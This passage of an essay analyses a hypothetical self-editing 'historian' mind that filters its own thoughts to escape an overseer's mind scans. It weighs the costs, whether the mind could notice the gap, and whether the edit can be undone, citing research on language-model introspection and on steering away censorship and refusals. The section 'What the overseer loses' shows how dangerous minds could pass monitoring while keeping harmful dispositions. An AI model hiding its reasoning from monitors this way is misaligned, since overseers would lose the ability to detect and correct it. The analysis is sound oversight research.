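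*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023) tested whether thoughts that mattered to people would rebound after suppression. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mamat and Anderson asked 120 adults in 16 countries to list things they feared might happen to them, along with neutral and hopeful events. Each event had a cue word. Over three days of online training, 61 participants practised suppressing some of their fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events, 36 times each.

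Immediately afterwards, participants remembered fewer details of the events they had suppressed than of comparable events they had not suppressed, and imagined the suppressed events less vividly. Only one of the 120 remembered more details of suppressed events than before the training. Among those who suppressed fears, 15 felt more anxious about these fears afterwards, but 15 also felt more anxious about fears they had not suppressed, so the training does not seem to have caused the increase.

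People who suppressed fears also improved more in overall mental health than people who suppressed neutral events, though the difference was only just significant. After three months, the groups no longer differed overall. The fear group still reported less depression than before training, and its more anxious members had benefited most.

This suggests that suppression need not backfire, but it would not be enough for the historian, because after three months participants remembered suppressed events as well as those they had not suppressed. This was so even though 82 per cent said they had kept suppressing the fears from the training.

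### The effort of stopping

Suppressing a memory takes effort. Niczyporuk cites studies in which people were worse at it when they were tired, short of sleep or busy with another task. In the meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues, people with psychological disorders or related symptoms did not show significant forgetting as a group, so those with the most troublesome thoughts may be the least able to suppress them.

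An edit would remove this limitation. The historian would not need to concentrate, and its filter could work as well at the end of a long day as at the start. But a person who finds suppression tiring, or sees that it is doing harm, can stop trying, whereas the historian's filter would keep activating whenever the right cue appeared, and any side effects would occur each time.

Niczyporuk suggests that a bad choice of what to suppress does less damage if the suppression is temporary. Someone facing an accusation might put it out of their mind to get through a hearing, then ask themselves that evening whether it was true. The historian would have no such chance to reconsider unless it had built one into the filter.

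## What is lost when a line of thought never starts

The historian's filter might run for decades, and nearly every thought it stopped would be lawful, because severe penalties favour a broad filter. So far, stopping a harmless thought, such as noticing that a clerk had entered the same ship twice, has counted as a small loss of 2.

Some permitted thoughts near the forbidden one may be worth much more. Overseers mostly ban conclusions that matter, and nearby questions tend to matter for the same reasons. Suppose a neighbouring country's harvest has failed while its merchants have contracts to ship grain abroad. Its government asks the archive what happened in other countries that kept exporting. The historian is allowed to answer, but that requires comparing shipments with harvests, and the filter blocks such comparisons. The historian might send back a scholarly page about rainfall that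 doesn't answer the question.

A conscientious historian broke even when the filter blocked five thoughts. If one of the five were the answer to this letter, worth 50 instead of 2, the historian's total loss would rise from 20 to 68, while the filter would still save only 20. The historian could not easily foresee this when it made the edit, because the letter might arrive years later.

### A parable about lightning

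Scott Alexander's *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes a forbidden truth so trivial that filtering it out might seem safe. In the parable, a government requires everybody to believe that thunder comes before lightning. Officials explain that moisture in a storm slows down light, and that people who think they saw the flash first have matched it with the wrong thunderclap. The question has no practical consequences, and even the meteorologists don't really care about it.

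Officials cannot admit that the belief is a pretence, so they have to present it as a scientific discovery. Some people take them at their word and politely try to correct the mistake. One person works out that rain could not slow light nearly enough. Another finds the opposite order in old books and wonders how the ancients consistently got something so simple wrong. A third watches storms carefully. The most curious people are the least likely to let the matter drop, so the officials destroy them first.

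Alexander's real-life model is the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich. As a young man, Kantorovich wrote to Stalin's government to explain how it could run the economy better, and historians are amazed that he survived.

In the parable, the damage then spreads to schools. Those that teach students to question things produce more heretics, so the government closes them or dismisses their teachers, while teachers who make students recite approved truths get promoted. If lightning heretics also tend to believe in global warming, opponents of that theory can ask why it attracts such people. Physicists also have to calculate the speed of light one way in thunderstorms and another way everywhere else.

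The first commenter under the essay objected that the example is too easy, because anyone can see that the claim is false and society gains nothing from it. Neither was true of Stalinism or medieval theology. The commenter also suggested a reply, that a pointless belief is an easy way to find out who might doubt the important ones. Still, a falsehood that people can check by looking out of the window will probably produce more heretics than one about a famine two generations ago, so the parable may exaggerate how quickly the damage would spread from the archive's ban.

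The ban also requires less than Alexander's government does, because the historian only has to avoid a truth. That leaves a gap in the historian's beliefs, but no falsehood for the evidence to contradict. Alexander's citizens have to believe a falsehood, which will contradict any evidence that bears on it.

But the most important difference is that Alexander's curious people stay curious and the authorities punish them, while a self-editing mind can remove its curiosity and keep its job. This is better for the historian than being destroyed, but it may be worse for everyone else. In the parable, the old books still exist and somebody may still wonder about them. If everyone who might have wondered had edited themselves, the authorities would have nobody to punish and the schools would stay open, but the mistake could last much longer.

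The damage would then spread through a mind instead of a society. Someone who counts five seconds between a flash and its thunder can work out that the storm is about 1.7 kilometres away, since sound travels at about 340 metres per second. A mind that had made itself unable to think that the flash came first could no longer use this method to tell when a storm was close enough that it should come down off a hill.

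Alexander doubts that anyone could confine such damage to one subject, and denies that there can be "a mind that questions the stars but never thinks to question the Bible". If he is right, the historian could not lose its curiosity about grain exports without becoming duller about everything. His evidence is mainly his impression of the scientists he has talked to. Yet plenty of people seem curious about their work and not about their finances. A direct edit might be narrower than anything education can achieve, but nobody has been able to test this.

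A mind that hides its thoughts would avoid most of these losses. Aaronson's *The Kolmogorov option* describes how the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov lived through Stalin's rule. He said nothing in public against the regime and built what Aaronson calls a bubble of truth in mathematics, where he trained students and quietly protected Jewish colleagues. This approach had a downside, since in 1936 he testified against his former mentor, by many accounts because the police were blackmailing him. But he could still think about what he did not say, so he could choose when to take a risk. He took one in 1940, when he published a paper supporting Mendelian genetics, which official Soviet doctrine rejected. If he had filtered out his doubts about the doctrine, he might not have noticed that genetics needed defending.

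### The cost of blocking every route

Even a mind that knew exactly what it was doing might have to give up several lawful thoughts to avoid one forbidden thought. Suppose the historian could list all the facts that lead to the conclusion about exports:

- A: the harvest before the second winter was large enough to feed the country
- B: the port shipped an unusual tonnage of grain that winter
- C: the ministry told starving districts that it had no grain to send
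- D: the treasury's income from the duty on exported grain doubled
- E: the duty was a fixed sum per ton and did not change

The forbidden conclusion follows from any of three pairs of facts: A and B, B and C, or D and E. The historian wants to keep enough of these facts out of its reasoning to break every pair. It has to block at least two, because no single fact appears in all three pairs. Blocking B and either D or E is enough.

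These facts also support lawful conclusions. B helps to explain six things, including why the harbour needed dredging and why the dockworkers went on strike. D helps to explain two, how the treasury paid for a railway and why the currency kept its value. E supports five lawful conclusions, so the historian prefers to block D rather than E. If it blocks B and D and can't reach the lost conclusions in any other way, it loses eight of them to avoid one thought. At 2 each, they are worth 16, which was enough in the earlier calculation to make the filter a bad choice for a conscientious historian.

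Blocking the fewest facts does not always preserve the most lawful conclusions. Instead of blocking B and D, the historian could block A, C and D. If A supported four lawful conclusions and C supported three, the historian would lose nine this way, compared with eight from blocking B and D. But if A and C supported only one each, the historian would lose only four.

To lose as little as possible, the historian would have to work out every route to the forbidden thought. It could not do that safely, so it would probably block more facts than it needed to.

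Much less would be lost if a gate stopped only the three combinations, provided it could act before the scan flagged the pair. The historian could still use B to explain the strike, as long as it never combined B with A or C.

The historian will probably also have to block more facts as it learns more. If it came across two more facts that together led to the conclusion, it would have to block one of those as well. If there were ten routes with no facts in common, it would have to block ten facts. True conclusions often have many independent pieces of evidence, whereas a false one may depend on a single bad argument, so avoiding a truth will usually require blocking more facts than avoiding a falsehood.

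The loss may be greater than eight conclusions, because historians use conclusions as premises. The reason for the strike might explain a later election, and the election might explain a change in the law. If each of the eight would have led to two more that the historian could not reach otherwise, the total loss would be 24.

### A rule that nobody can review

A historian that cannot think about the exports also cannot properly judge whether the ban is right. It can remember the ban's wording, but judging it requires considering whether the conclusion is true, whom it would hurt and who would benefit from knowing it. The filter would stop most of this reasoning before it began.

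The rule may also change. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the government lifts the ban. The chance that the ban is still in force after 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the filter will probably outlast it. Even if a colleague told the historian that it could now study the exports, a filter that reacted to the subject might keep it from following this up.

This could make a filter that was worth installing do more harm than good. In the earlier calculation, a historian that cared only about itself saved 20 with its filter and lost 16, for a gain of 4. Suppose the same odds apply each year until the government lifts the ban after five years, but the filter stays in place for 20. The historian gains 20 in total while the ban lasts. For the remaining 15 years it has no penalty to avoid, but it still loses 16 a year, or 240 in total.

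People who only hide their opinions can notice such a change and respond to it. The economist Timur Kuran studied them in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He defines "preference falsification" as publicly conveying a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes the definition. These people still have their private preference, and hiding it is unpleasant. According to a summary of his argument on the educational website Living Economics, dissidents long to speak and do so once they believe enough others agree with them. If each person needs only slightly more support than the last to speak up, one small event can start a rapid reversal. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran discussed how this makes revolutions hard to predict.

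A few thought filters could prevent such a reversal. Suppose ten historians privately believe that exports caused the famine. The first will say so alone, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the third has installed a filter, only the first two speak, because the fourth is waiting for three people and hears only two. That one filter keeps eight historians quiet, although seven of them still believe that exports caused the famine.

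Kuran also thought that private beliefs can disappear. In Living Economics' summary, a belief is "unthinkable" when people regard anyone who entertains it as uncivil or immoral. If nobody says it in public, it may eventually become "unthought", meaning it no longer occurs to anyone.

A thought filter would take the historian from the unthinkable to the unthought in an afternoon. A society can make the same change without anyone losing a belief, because the people who held it may die and their grandchildren may never hear of it. Kuran's claim is therefore not evidence that one mind could make the change. But it does describe the result, a rule that needs no enforcement because nobody can think of breaking it, and that nobody has any reason to reconsider.

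Alexander suggests that people who see through an orthodoxy they cannot safely challenge should form a whisper network, to keep some review going. Its members would quietly warn others which subjects are dangerous and keep them from overreacting. A medieval monk who has just learned that God may not exist, for example, might start to doubt whether Jerusalem does. Alexander adds that some heresies are wrong, and that the network may be the only place where people can debate them well enough to be sure.

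A filtered historian would be useless to such a network. It could not tell a student where the danger lay, except by repeating the official wording. The filter would prevent it from defending the official explanation as well as from refuting it. If drought did cause the famine, the best way to show this would be to examine the exports and find that they were too small to matter, and the historian could not examine them.

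In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), the philosopher Quassim Cassam describes "stealthy vices", intellectual faults that make themselves hard to detect. Closed-mindedness is one, because it takes a fairly open mind to consider seriously that one's mind might be closed. Cassam discusses senior Israeli intelligence officers who, in 1973, stuck to their view that war was unlikely despite growing signs that Egypt and Syria were about to attack.

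Those officers learned they were wrong when the attack came. The historian could not expect a correction like that, since the famine ended two generations ago. To ask whether its filter was too broad, it would have to think about which questions about exports were harmless, and a broad enough filter would stop that thought as well.

### What the overseer loses

Self-filtering may be welcome to an overseer that wants nobody to conclude that exports caused the famine. But if the overseer scans minds because some of them are dangerous, filtering could remove the information it needs.

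Suppose a scan is used to find minds that would forge records for money. Of 10,000 minds, 100 (1 per cent) are dangerous in this way. The scan catches 90 per cent of the dangerous minds and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, so it misses 10 dangerous minds and passes 9,702 harmless ones. Of the 9,712 minds with a clean scan, 10 are dangerous. A clean result therefore lowers the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.10 per cent, which is quite reassuring.

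Now suppose that half of the dangerous minds install filters that remove the thought the scan detects but leave the disposition to forge. All 50 pass. The scan catches 45 of the other 50 and misses five, so 55 of the 9,757 minds with a clean scan are dangerous. The risk after a clean scan rises to about 0.56 per cent, more than five times what it was. The overseer might even think things had improved, because the number of flags would fall from 288 to 243.

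More generally, let p be the share of minds that are dangerous, r the share of dangerous minds that the scan catches if they have no filter, f the share of harmless minds that it wrongly flags, and s the share of dangerous minds that install a filter. Then

risk after a clean scan = p × (1 − r × (1 − s)) / (p × (1 − r × (1 − s)) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)).

If every dangerous mind installed a filter, the risk after a clean scan would be 1.02 per cent, slightly higher than without a scan, because the scan would remove only harmless minds from the group.

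This holds only if the disposition survives the edit, and it might not. Forging a ledger takes planning, and a mind that cannot think about forgery may be unable to commit it, in which case the filter would make the mind safer. The disposition is more likely to survive when the conduct needs little thought, such as rounding every doubtful figure in a client's favour. In what Bostrom and Shulman call mind crime, imagining a victim may create one, so removing the thought would remove the harm.

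Penalising a language model's written reasoning can remove the sign of bad conduct while the conduct continues. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) list training against a monitor among the things that can make this reasoning less useful for monitoring. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains.

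OpenAI had already recommended a precaution in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI advises hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during training, to keep models from learning to evade monitoring.

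An overseer of self-editing minds could follow the same principle by reading thoughts but penalising only conduct. If the minds believed this, they would have little reason to filter themselves, and a clean scan would still be informative. The overseer would have to tolerate minds that thought about forgery but never forged anything. It would also have to avoid acting on what it read, because a mind that lost its job after a scan would see that as a penalty even if the overseer didn't call it one.

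### Thoughts that good people do not have

A missing thought may not always be a loss. Most parents would want a babysitter who never thinks of hurting the child, rather than one who considers it every evening and always decides against it. Several philosophers have argued that good character consists partly in not having such thoughts.

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person may regard some actions as unthinkable and refuse even to treat them as options. He was criticising utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever has the best consequences. To such a person, weighing the advantages of a massacre would already be a moral failure. In a later essay, Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man first reflects that morality permits a husband to save his wife in such situations, he has had, in Williams's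 phrase, "one thought too many".

Williams returned to the subject in *Moral Incapacity* (1993). Someone who says that they cannot betray a friend may have thought about it and discovered that they can't, and this shows what they care about. They don't mean that they would try and fail, as they might with a heavy weight.

Harry Frankfurt went further and argued that people need such limits to be anyone in particular. He gives the example of a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child, but then finds she cannot do it. Unlike an addict who struggles against a craving, she does not want to be rid of what stops her. For Frankfurt, a person who could bring themselves to do anything would be no freer than this mother, because they would have no settled character for their choices to express.

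In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell builds on Aristotle's distinction between virtue and mere self-control. Suppose two people each find a wallet full of cash and return it. The first has to overcome a strong desire to keep the money. The second is honest and doesn't see the money as a reason to keep the wallet. McDowell would say that virtue has silenced that reason in the second person, while in the first a stronger reason has only outweighed it.

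If these philosophers are right, a thought filter could be an achievement. Parents spend years trying to raise children who would never think of being cruel. A self-editing mind that recognised its own cruel streak could deliberately do the same, and it seems odd to admire people who owe their decency to a lucky upbringing but object to a mind that chose it. The earlier calculation would also be wrong for such a mind, because it gave every harmless-looking thought a positive value, when losing the idea of hurting a child would be a gain even if nobody scanned for it.

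But a filter installed from fear may not qualify. McDowell's honest person does not treat the money as a reason because they understand the situation correctly, including whose wallet it is. The historian stops reasoning because it has made itself unable to understand the situation. It has not discovered that the tonnages are irrelevant to the cause of the famine, and it understands that cause no better than a mind that never read them.

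Williams's test gives a similar result. Someone who cannot betray a friend could, on reflection, explain this by what they care about. Before its edit, the historian mainly considered how likely a flag was and how much harm it would do. If the overseer had forbidden the drought explanation instead, the same reasoning would have led the historian to block that explanation. Its new incapacity therefore reflects the overseer's preferences and its own wish to survive, and very little else about the historian.

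Frankfurt's test is whether the mind would want to keep its limitation. The mother in Frankfurt's example would not accept a cure for her love, even if it were free. Before the edit, however, the historian would surely have said that it did not want to keep the filter once the scans stopped. It might be content after the edit, but this would prove little, because the filter would have removed the thoughts that might have made it discontented.

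A filter that began in fear could still end in conviction, but only if it let the mind think about why the forbidden thing was wrong. Many children first stop hitting others because they are afraid of punishment, and later would not consider it. By then they understand that hitting hurts, and can give that reason themselves. The historian's filter would block most of the thoughts needed to reach that kind of understanding.

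The subject of the blocked thought also matters. Williams and Frankfurt mainly discuss actions, whereas the archive's ban concerns a fact about the past. Being unable to consider starving a province would make someone a better official, but a historian who could not consider that somebody had starved one would be worse at the work without being any kinder.

Loyalty can make good people slow to believe certain things. A loyal friend may not suspect someone of theft even when money is missing and a stranger would be suspicious, and a defender of the filter might argue that a loyal citizen should be equally slow to suspect the government. But a loyal friend who saw the theft would eventually believe it, and loyalty that survived any evidence would look more like a refusal to face facts. The historian's filter is designed to keep evidence from ever changing the historian's mind.

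Some filters that begin partly in fear might pass all of these tests. Suppose an overseer scans a mind for mind crime. The mind fears the penalty, but it is also horrified by the thought of creating a being inside itself and tormenting it, and would want to be incapable of this even if the scans ended. It edits itself so that it never starts to imagine such a being in enough detail to create one. It can still recognise cruelty in others, explain why cruelty is wrong and argue about whether the overseer's rule is too strict. The historian could not build a filter like this, because its overseer forbids it to understand what happened.

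## Whether the mind can tell that something is missing

In the novel, O'Brien shows Winston a photograph proving that three men confessed to crimes they could not have committed. He then burns it and says it never existed. Winston protests that they both remember it, and O'Brien replies that he does not. Winston feels defeated because this may be true. If O'Brien has really forgotten the photograph, he has also forgotten denying that he remembers it, and "forgotten the act of forgetting". Yudkowsky quotes the scene in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* and doubts that a mind could really do this.

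A self-editing mind might hide the gap from itself by deleting several memories at once. A historian that remembered the ban could probably still work out that something was missing, because it would know that one conclusion about the famine is forbidden, that it can edit itself, and that it never thinks about that conclusion. To try to prevent this, the historian could delete its memory of the ban too, but that would make it less safe in one way, because it would no longer know which conversations to avoid.

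### The logic of unawareness

A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS, so it never occurred to her to wonder whether a patient had it. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. The example comes from *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998), an economics paper that examines whether the usual models of knowledge can describe a mind like hers.

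Those models start from a set of possible situations, called states. An event is the set of states in which something is true, such as those in which exports caused the famine. Let Ω be the set of all states and ∅ the empty set. K(E) is the set of states in which the historian knows that event E has happened, U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ means "all the other states". The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∩ means "and". Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions:

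- U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If the historian is unaware of something, it does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- K(U(E)) = ∅. The historian never knows that it is unaware of a particular thing.
- U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If the historian is unaware of something, it is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The usual models add that K(Ω) = Ω, which means that a mind knows whatever is true in every state. This rules out unawareness in four steps:

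1. Suppose the historian is unaware of E. By the third condition, it is also unaware of U(E), its own unawareness.
2. By the first condition, applied to U(E), it does not know that it does not know U(E).
3. By the second condition, it does not know U(E) in any state, so ¬K(U(E)) = Ω.
4. But the historian knows whatever is true in every state, so it does know that it does not know U(E), which contradicts step 2.

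The historian therefore cannot be unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues show that even without the extra assumption, if a mind still knows whatever follows from what it knows, then being unaware of one thing means it knows nothing at all. A historian unaware of the exports would not even know that there had been a famine.

They also show how a promising model can fail. In their version of a Sherlock Holmes story, the dog barks at human intruders and the cat howls at dogs. One night neither makes a sound. Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson infers nothing. Watson does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But in this model he is aware of being unaware of it, which breaks the third condition.

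*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) disputes the general result, arguing that the theorem does not show that the usual models cannot represent unawareness. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason to think the usual models fail for more than one of them.

Two repairs block the proof at its last step. In one, from 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern attached awareness to sentences instead of sets of states. As Halpern and Piermont explain in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a mind explicitly knows a sentence only if it is aware of the sentence and the sentence is true in every state the mind considers possible. So a historian that is unaware of the exports does not explicitly know even that the exports either caused the famine or did not.

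*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) keeps sets of states but uses several, some with richer vocabularies than others. The historian's own states might describe rainfall and harvests but not exports. The statement in step 3 would then not exist in the historian's vocabulary, so the historian could not be expected to know it.

With either repair, O'Brien would not have to forget the forgetting separately. Any sentence about being unaware of the exports mentions the exports, so a historian who lacked the idea of them could not form the sentence. But "I edited myself last Tuesday" does not mention the exports, so the historian would have to delete that memory as well.

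### Knowing that there is a gap

The second condition only prevents the historian from knowing which particular thing it is unaware of. It may still know that there is something. Halpern and Leandro Rêgo expressed this as

X(∃x ¬A(x)),

where X means "explicitly knows" and A means "is aware of". The historian knows that there is some sentence x of which it is unaware.

To model this, Halpern and Piermont use what they call shadow propositions, placeholders for ideas that a mind cannot describe. The historian might consider it possible that something it cannot think about happened that winter. It could reason about the placeholder and conclude, for example, that it must have acquired any blind spot after it joined the archive.

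But the historian needs a reason to suspect a gap. Halpern and Piermont give the example of a restaurant that does not display its hygiene grade. A customer who knows about the grading system can infer that the grade is probably poor, but one who has never heard of grades won't notice that one is missing. Similarly, if the historian does not expect to have thoughts about exports, it can't infer anything from their absence.

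### People who do not notice a loss

People can miss much more obvious gaps. In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the term anosognosia for patients' failure to recognise their own disability. After a stroke, someone whose left arm is paralysed may insist it works. Asked to raise it, they may claim to have done so, or say they are tired or have arthritis. In a related condition, Anton's syndrome, people blinded by damage to the brain's visual areas say they can see, and may blame their mistakes on poor light.

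Wishful thinking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Doctors see anosognosia more often in people paralysed on the left side than on the right, although losing the use of the right arm is worse for most people. (The comparison is imperfect, because damage that paralyses the right side often affects speech, which makes these patients harder to question.)

In 1995 the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran described a woman who denied that her left arm was paralysed until he put cold water in her left ear. She then said it had been paralysed for days. Hours later she denied the paralysis again, and believed she had told him the arm was fine. This is a single case, but it suggests that a mind can store the truth about its own loss and usually be unable to reach it. The same could be true of a historian with a gate.

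These patients did not choose their condition, and an injury may damage whatever normally checks on the arm. The historian could still be able to examine itself after its edit. But an arm that will not move is a much plainer clue than anything the historian is likely to find.

### Whether language models notice changes inside them

Researchers can test language models more directly, by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it detected the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a word such as "bread", then added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

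In one failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense. The model normally said the word was an accident, but when Lindsey had also planted the concept in its earlier activations, it said the word was intended. The historian might likewise accept an installed distaste for port ledgers as its own if the edit also supplied what the historian would find when looking for a reason.

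Models can also detect a change without knowing what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on where in the network the concept was injected, one of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". This looks a little like Halpern and Rêgo's formula, except that the model gives a wrong answer for what it can't identify.

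The reports may be weaker evidence of introspection than they seem. At one setting, an injection also led Qwen to claim 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Several models often classified these as injections too. When Llama-3.1-70B could choose between a changed prompt, a changed internal state and no change, it did little better than guessing. Singh and colleagues conclude that such models may be detecting anything unusual, rather than changes to their internal states in particular.

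A model's denial is not reliable either. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of an injection inside a Qwen model that denied there was one. Detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent.

Training may explain some of these denials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces them partly to "gate" features that produce "no" by default. These features block a report, whereas the historian's gate would block reasoning. In another model, Gemma3-27B, removing a trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) could also suppress a model's report of where a change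 had occurred, although other components still supplied the location.

Making a model more likely to report that a concept was injected does not always help it identify the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that handle images, found that an adjustment of this kind restored correct reports with one prompt. With another prompt, the model reported injections more often but was no better at naming the concept.

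So if somebody asked the historian whether it had a filter, a sincere "no" would be weak evidence that it had none. A thought scan might detect signs of the edit that the historian could not report. The historian would probably be more likely to notice the filter if it had read that such filters exist.

Most of these experiments add something to a model, whereas a filter removes something. The closest test of a removal is in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026). Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero. When the researchers applied strong enough dropout to one of two sentences, all eight models identified the affected sentence at least about 80 per cent of the time. When the models were given a single sentence and asked whether it had been altered, most answered yes at least 66 per cent of the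 time at the highest dropout strengths. No model answered yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time when nothing had changed.

Suppose 66 per cent of minds that had edited themselves suspected an edit, as did 12.6 per cent of minds that had not. If one mind in ten had edited itself, only about 37 per cent of those that suspected an edit would be right.

The historian would probably find its own edit harder to detect. The highest strengths in this test zeroed 46 to 86 per cent of the affected activations, depending on the model, and only while the model read one sentence. A thought filter would be far more selective and permanent, so the historian would have no normal state to compare it with. No model in these experiments was asked whether it had permanently lost some knowledge.

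### The clues that remain

The historian might be more likely to find the filter by examining its life than by examining its mind. Its work, surroundings and colleagues could all reveal the filter, unless further edits led the historian to explain these clues away.

Those edits may not be worth making. The overseer forbids a conclusion about exports but has not forbidden the historian to know that it has a filter, so a clue is dangerous only if following it up might lead to a flag. If the chance of that is 0.01, and a flag carries the earlier penalty of 400, hiding the clue prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 400 = 4, the value of two harmless thoughts. For a historian one flag away from destruction, hiding it would prevent an expected loss of 40, the value of 20 harmless thoughts.

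**Boredom with no reason.** The historian enjoys tax rolls and parish registers but finds port ledgers unbearably dull, although they are much the same kind of document. It could give itself a reason, such as the belief that an earlier scholar had already found everything of interest in them. But the historian will act on this false belief by steering students away from the ledgers, and it will be unable to find the scholar's book when one of them asks for it. It could also make itself equally bored by all tables of figures, which would leave no contrast to notice but would ruin much of its other work.

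**Records that contradict memory.** The archive's register shows that the historian borrowed 300 port records, but the historian remembers none of them. A clerk might have entered one loan by mistake, but hardly 300. The historian can't destroy this evidence as O'Brien could burn the photograph, because the register belongs to the archive and the historian can change only itself. It could install the belief that somebody else had used its name, but then it ought to report a theft, and an investigation would bring up the records again. It could instead come to distrust the whole register, but historians use such registers to establish who had seen a document and when, so it would lose this evidence for every other subject too.

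A mind might notice a filter because it fails unusually often on one kind of task. Suppose the historian normally answers nine questions in ten correctly, but gets only three out of ten right when they involve trade during a famine. If it were as good at these questions as at others, it would score this low by chance only about once in 110,000 sets of ten. Comparing it with an unfiltered copy would make the weakness even clearer.

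The historian could tell itself that trade is not its subject, much as a patient with anosognosia blames arthritis. But it would then send trade questions to colleagues, whose answers might contain what it was trying to avoid. It could stop keeping score, but then it would also miss ordinary weaknesses, such as misreading one province's handwriting. It could remove the contrast completely only by doing equally badly on everything, and so losing six correct answers in every ten.

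A colleague could tell the historian that it has a filter. If the colleague mentioned exports, the historian would have the missing idea at once, like the doctor who hears of AIDS, unless a gate kept it from understanding the sentence. A more careful colleague might say only that there is something the historian cannot think about, which would give it the general knowledge that Halpern and Rêgo's formula describes without the forbidden content.

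Even this could change what the historian believes about other things. Halpern and Piermont describe someone who thinks another person is behaving irrationally, then notices a fact he had overlooked and realises the other person may have had good reasons. The historian may have thought its colleagues unfriendly because they fell silent whenever it mentioned the second winter of the famine. Now it might suspect they were protecting it.

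The historian could explain away the colleague's remark by deciding that the colleague was joking or malicious. It would then have to doubt other things the colleague told it, such as the date of a ledger or a warning about a forged letter. If nine more colleagues told it the same thing, it would have to distrust all ten, and would have nobody left to check its work.

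## Whether the edit can be removed

Suppose the government lifts the ban and the historian no longer needs its filter. How hard the filter would be to remove depends on which of the four designs the historian chose. It might have to remove a gate, restore a motive, relearn what it deleted, or learn what it had never let itself read. In each case, it would also have to deal with whatever it had come to believe while the filter was working.

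### Lifting a gate

A historian with a gate still knows the tonnages and the harvest returns, and only has to regain the ability to compare them. Work on language models suggests this could be fairly easy. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) examined three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. On politically sensitive prompts, the models skipped their written reasoning 60 to 75 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent or less on other prompts, including harmful ones.

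In one of these models, the researchers found a single direction, or pattern, in its internal activity that tracked the suppression. The stronger the pattern was, the more likely the model was to skip its reasoning. When they reversed the pattern, the model reasoned again and could explain why the events in Tiananmen Square are a taboo subject. They measured how likely the model was to start reasoning and gave sample answers, but they did not show how often the restored reasoning was good.

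When Cyberey and Evans cancelled the pattern, leaving it neither present nor reversed, the model was about equally likely to reason or not, so they had to push it the other way. It is hard to know how far to push. When they asked about Taiwan's independence, the model at first skipped its reasoning and repeated the official position that there is only one China. After a moderate push, it reasoned and acknowledged that the question was complex, but after a push three times as strong, it described Taiwan as an independent nation.

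The stronger push may have uncovered an answer that the gate had hidden, or it may have created a new bias. A historian that lifted its gate this way could blame exports for the famine because of the push rather than the evidence. A copy from before the edit would help, since the historian could stop pushing once it reasoned about exports much as the copy did.

Removing one filter may also disable others. Cyberey and Evans found a similar direction for refusing requests in eight ordinary chat models, and reversing it cut the probability of refusing a harmful request to less than 10 per cent in most of them. The historian might have used the same mechanism to keep itself from imagining a tormented being in enough detail to create one. Carelessly removing the filter on port records could then remove that protection too.

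A gate can also remain after it seems to have been removed. The company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its censorship and found none on a fixed set of test questions. Rager and colleagues confirmed that the retrained model answered freely at full precision. But a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, refused 10 groups of topics that the full version did not. Perplexity had been offering the compressed version to customers and fixed the problem by April 2025.

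One possible explanation is that the retraining had only just moved the model past the point where it refused. Suppose a gate closes when some signal is 0.5 or more, and retraining lowers the signal from 0.62 to 0.47. The gate now stays open, but rounding the signal to one decimal place gives 0.5, which closes it again. If a historian had opened its gate by a similarly narrow margin, the gate might close again when the historian moved to a cheaper computer that rounds numbers more coarsely, so the historian should repeat its tests after any such move.

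### Restoring a motive

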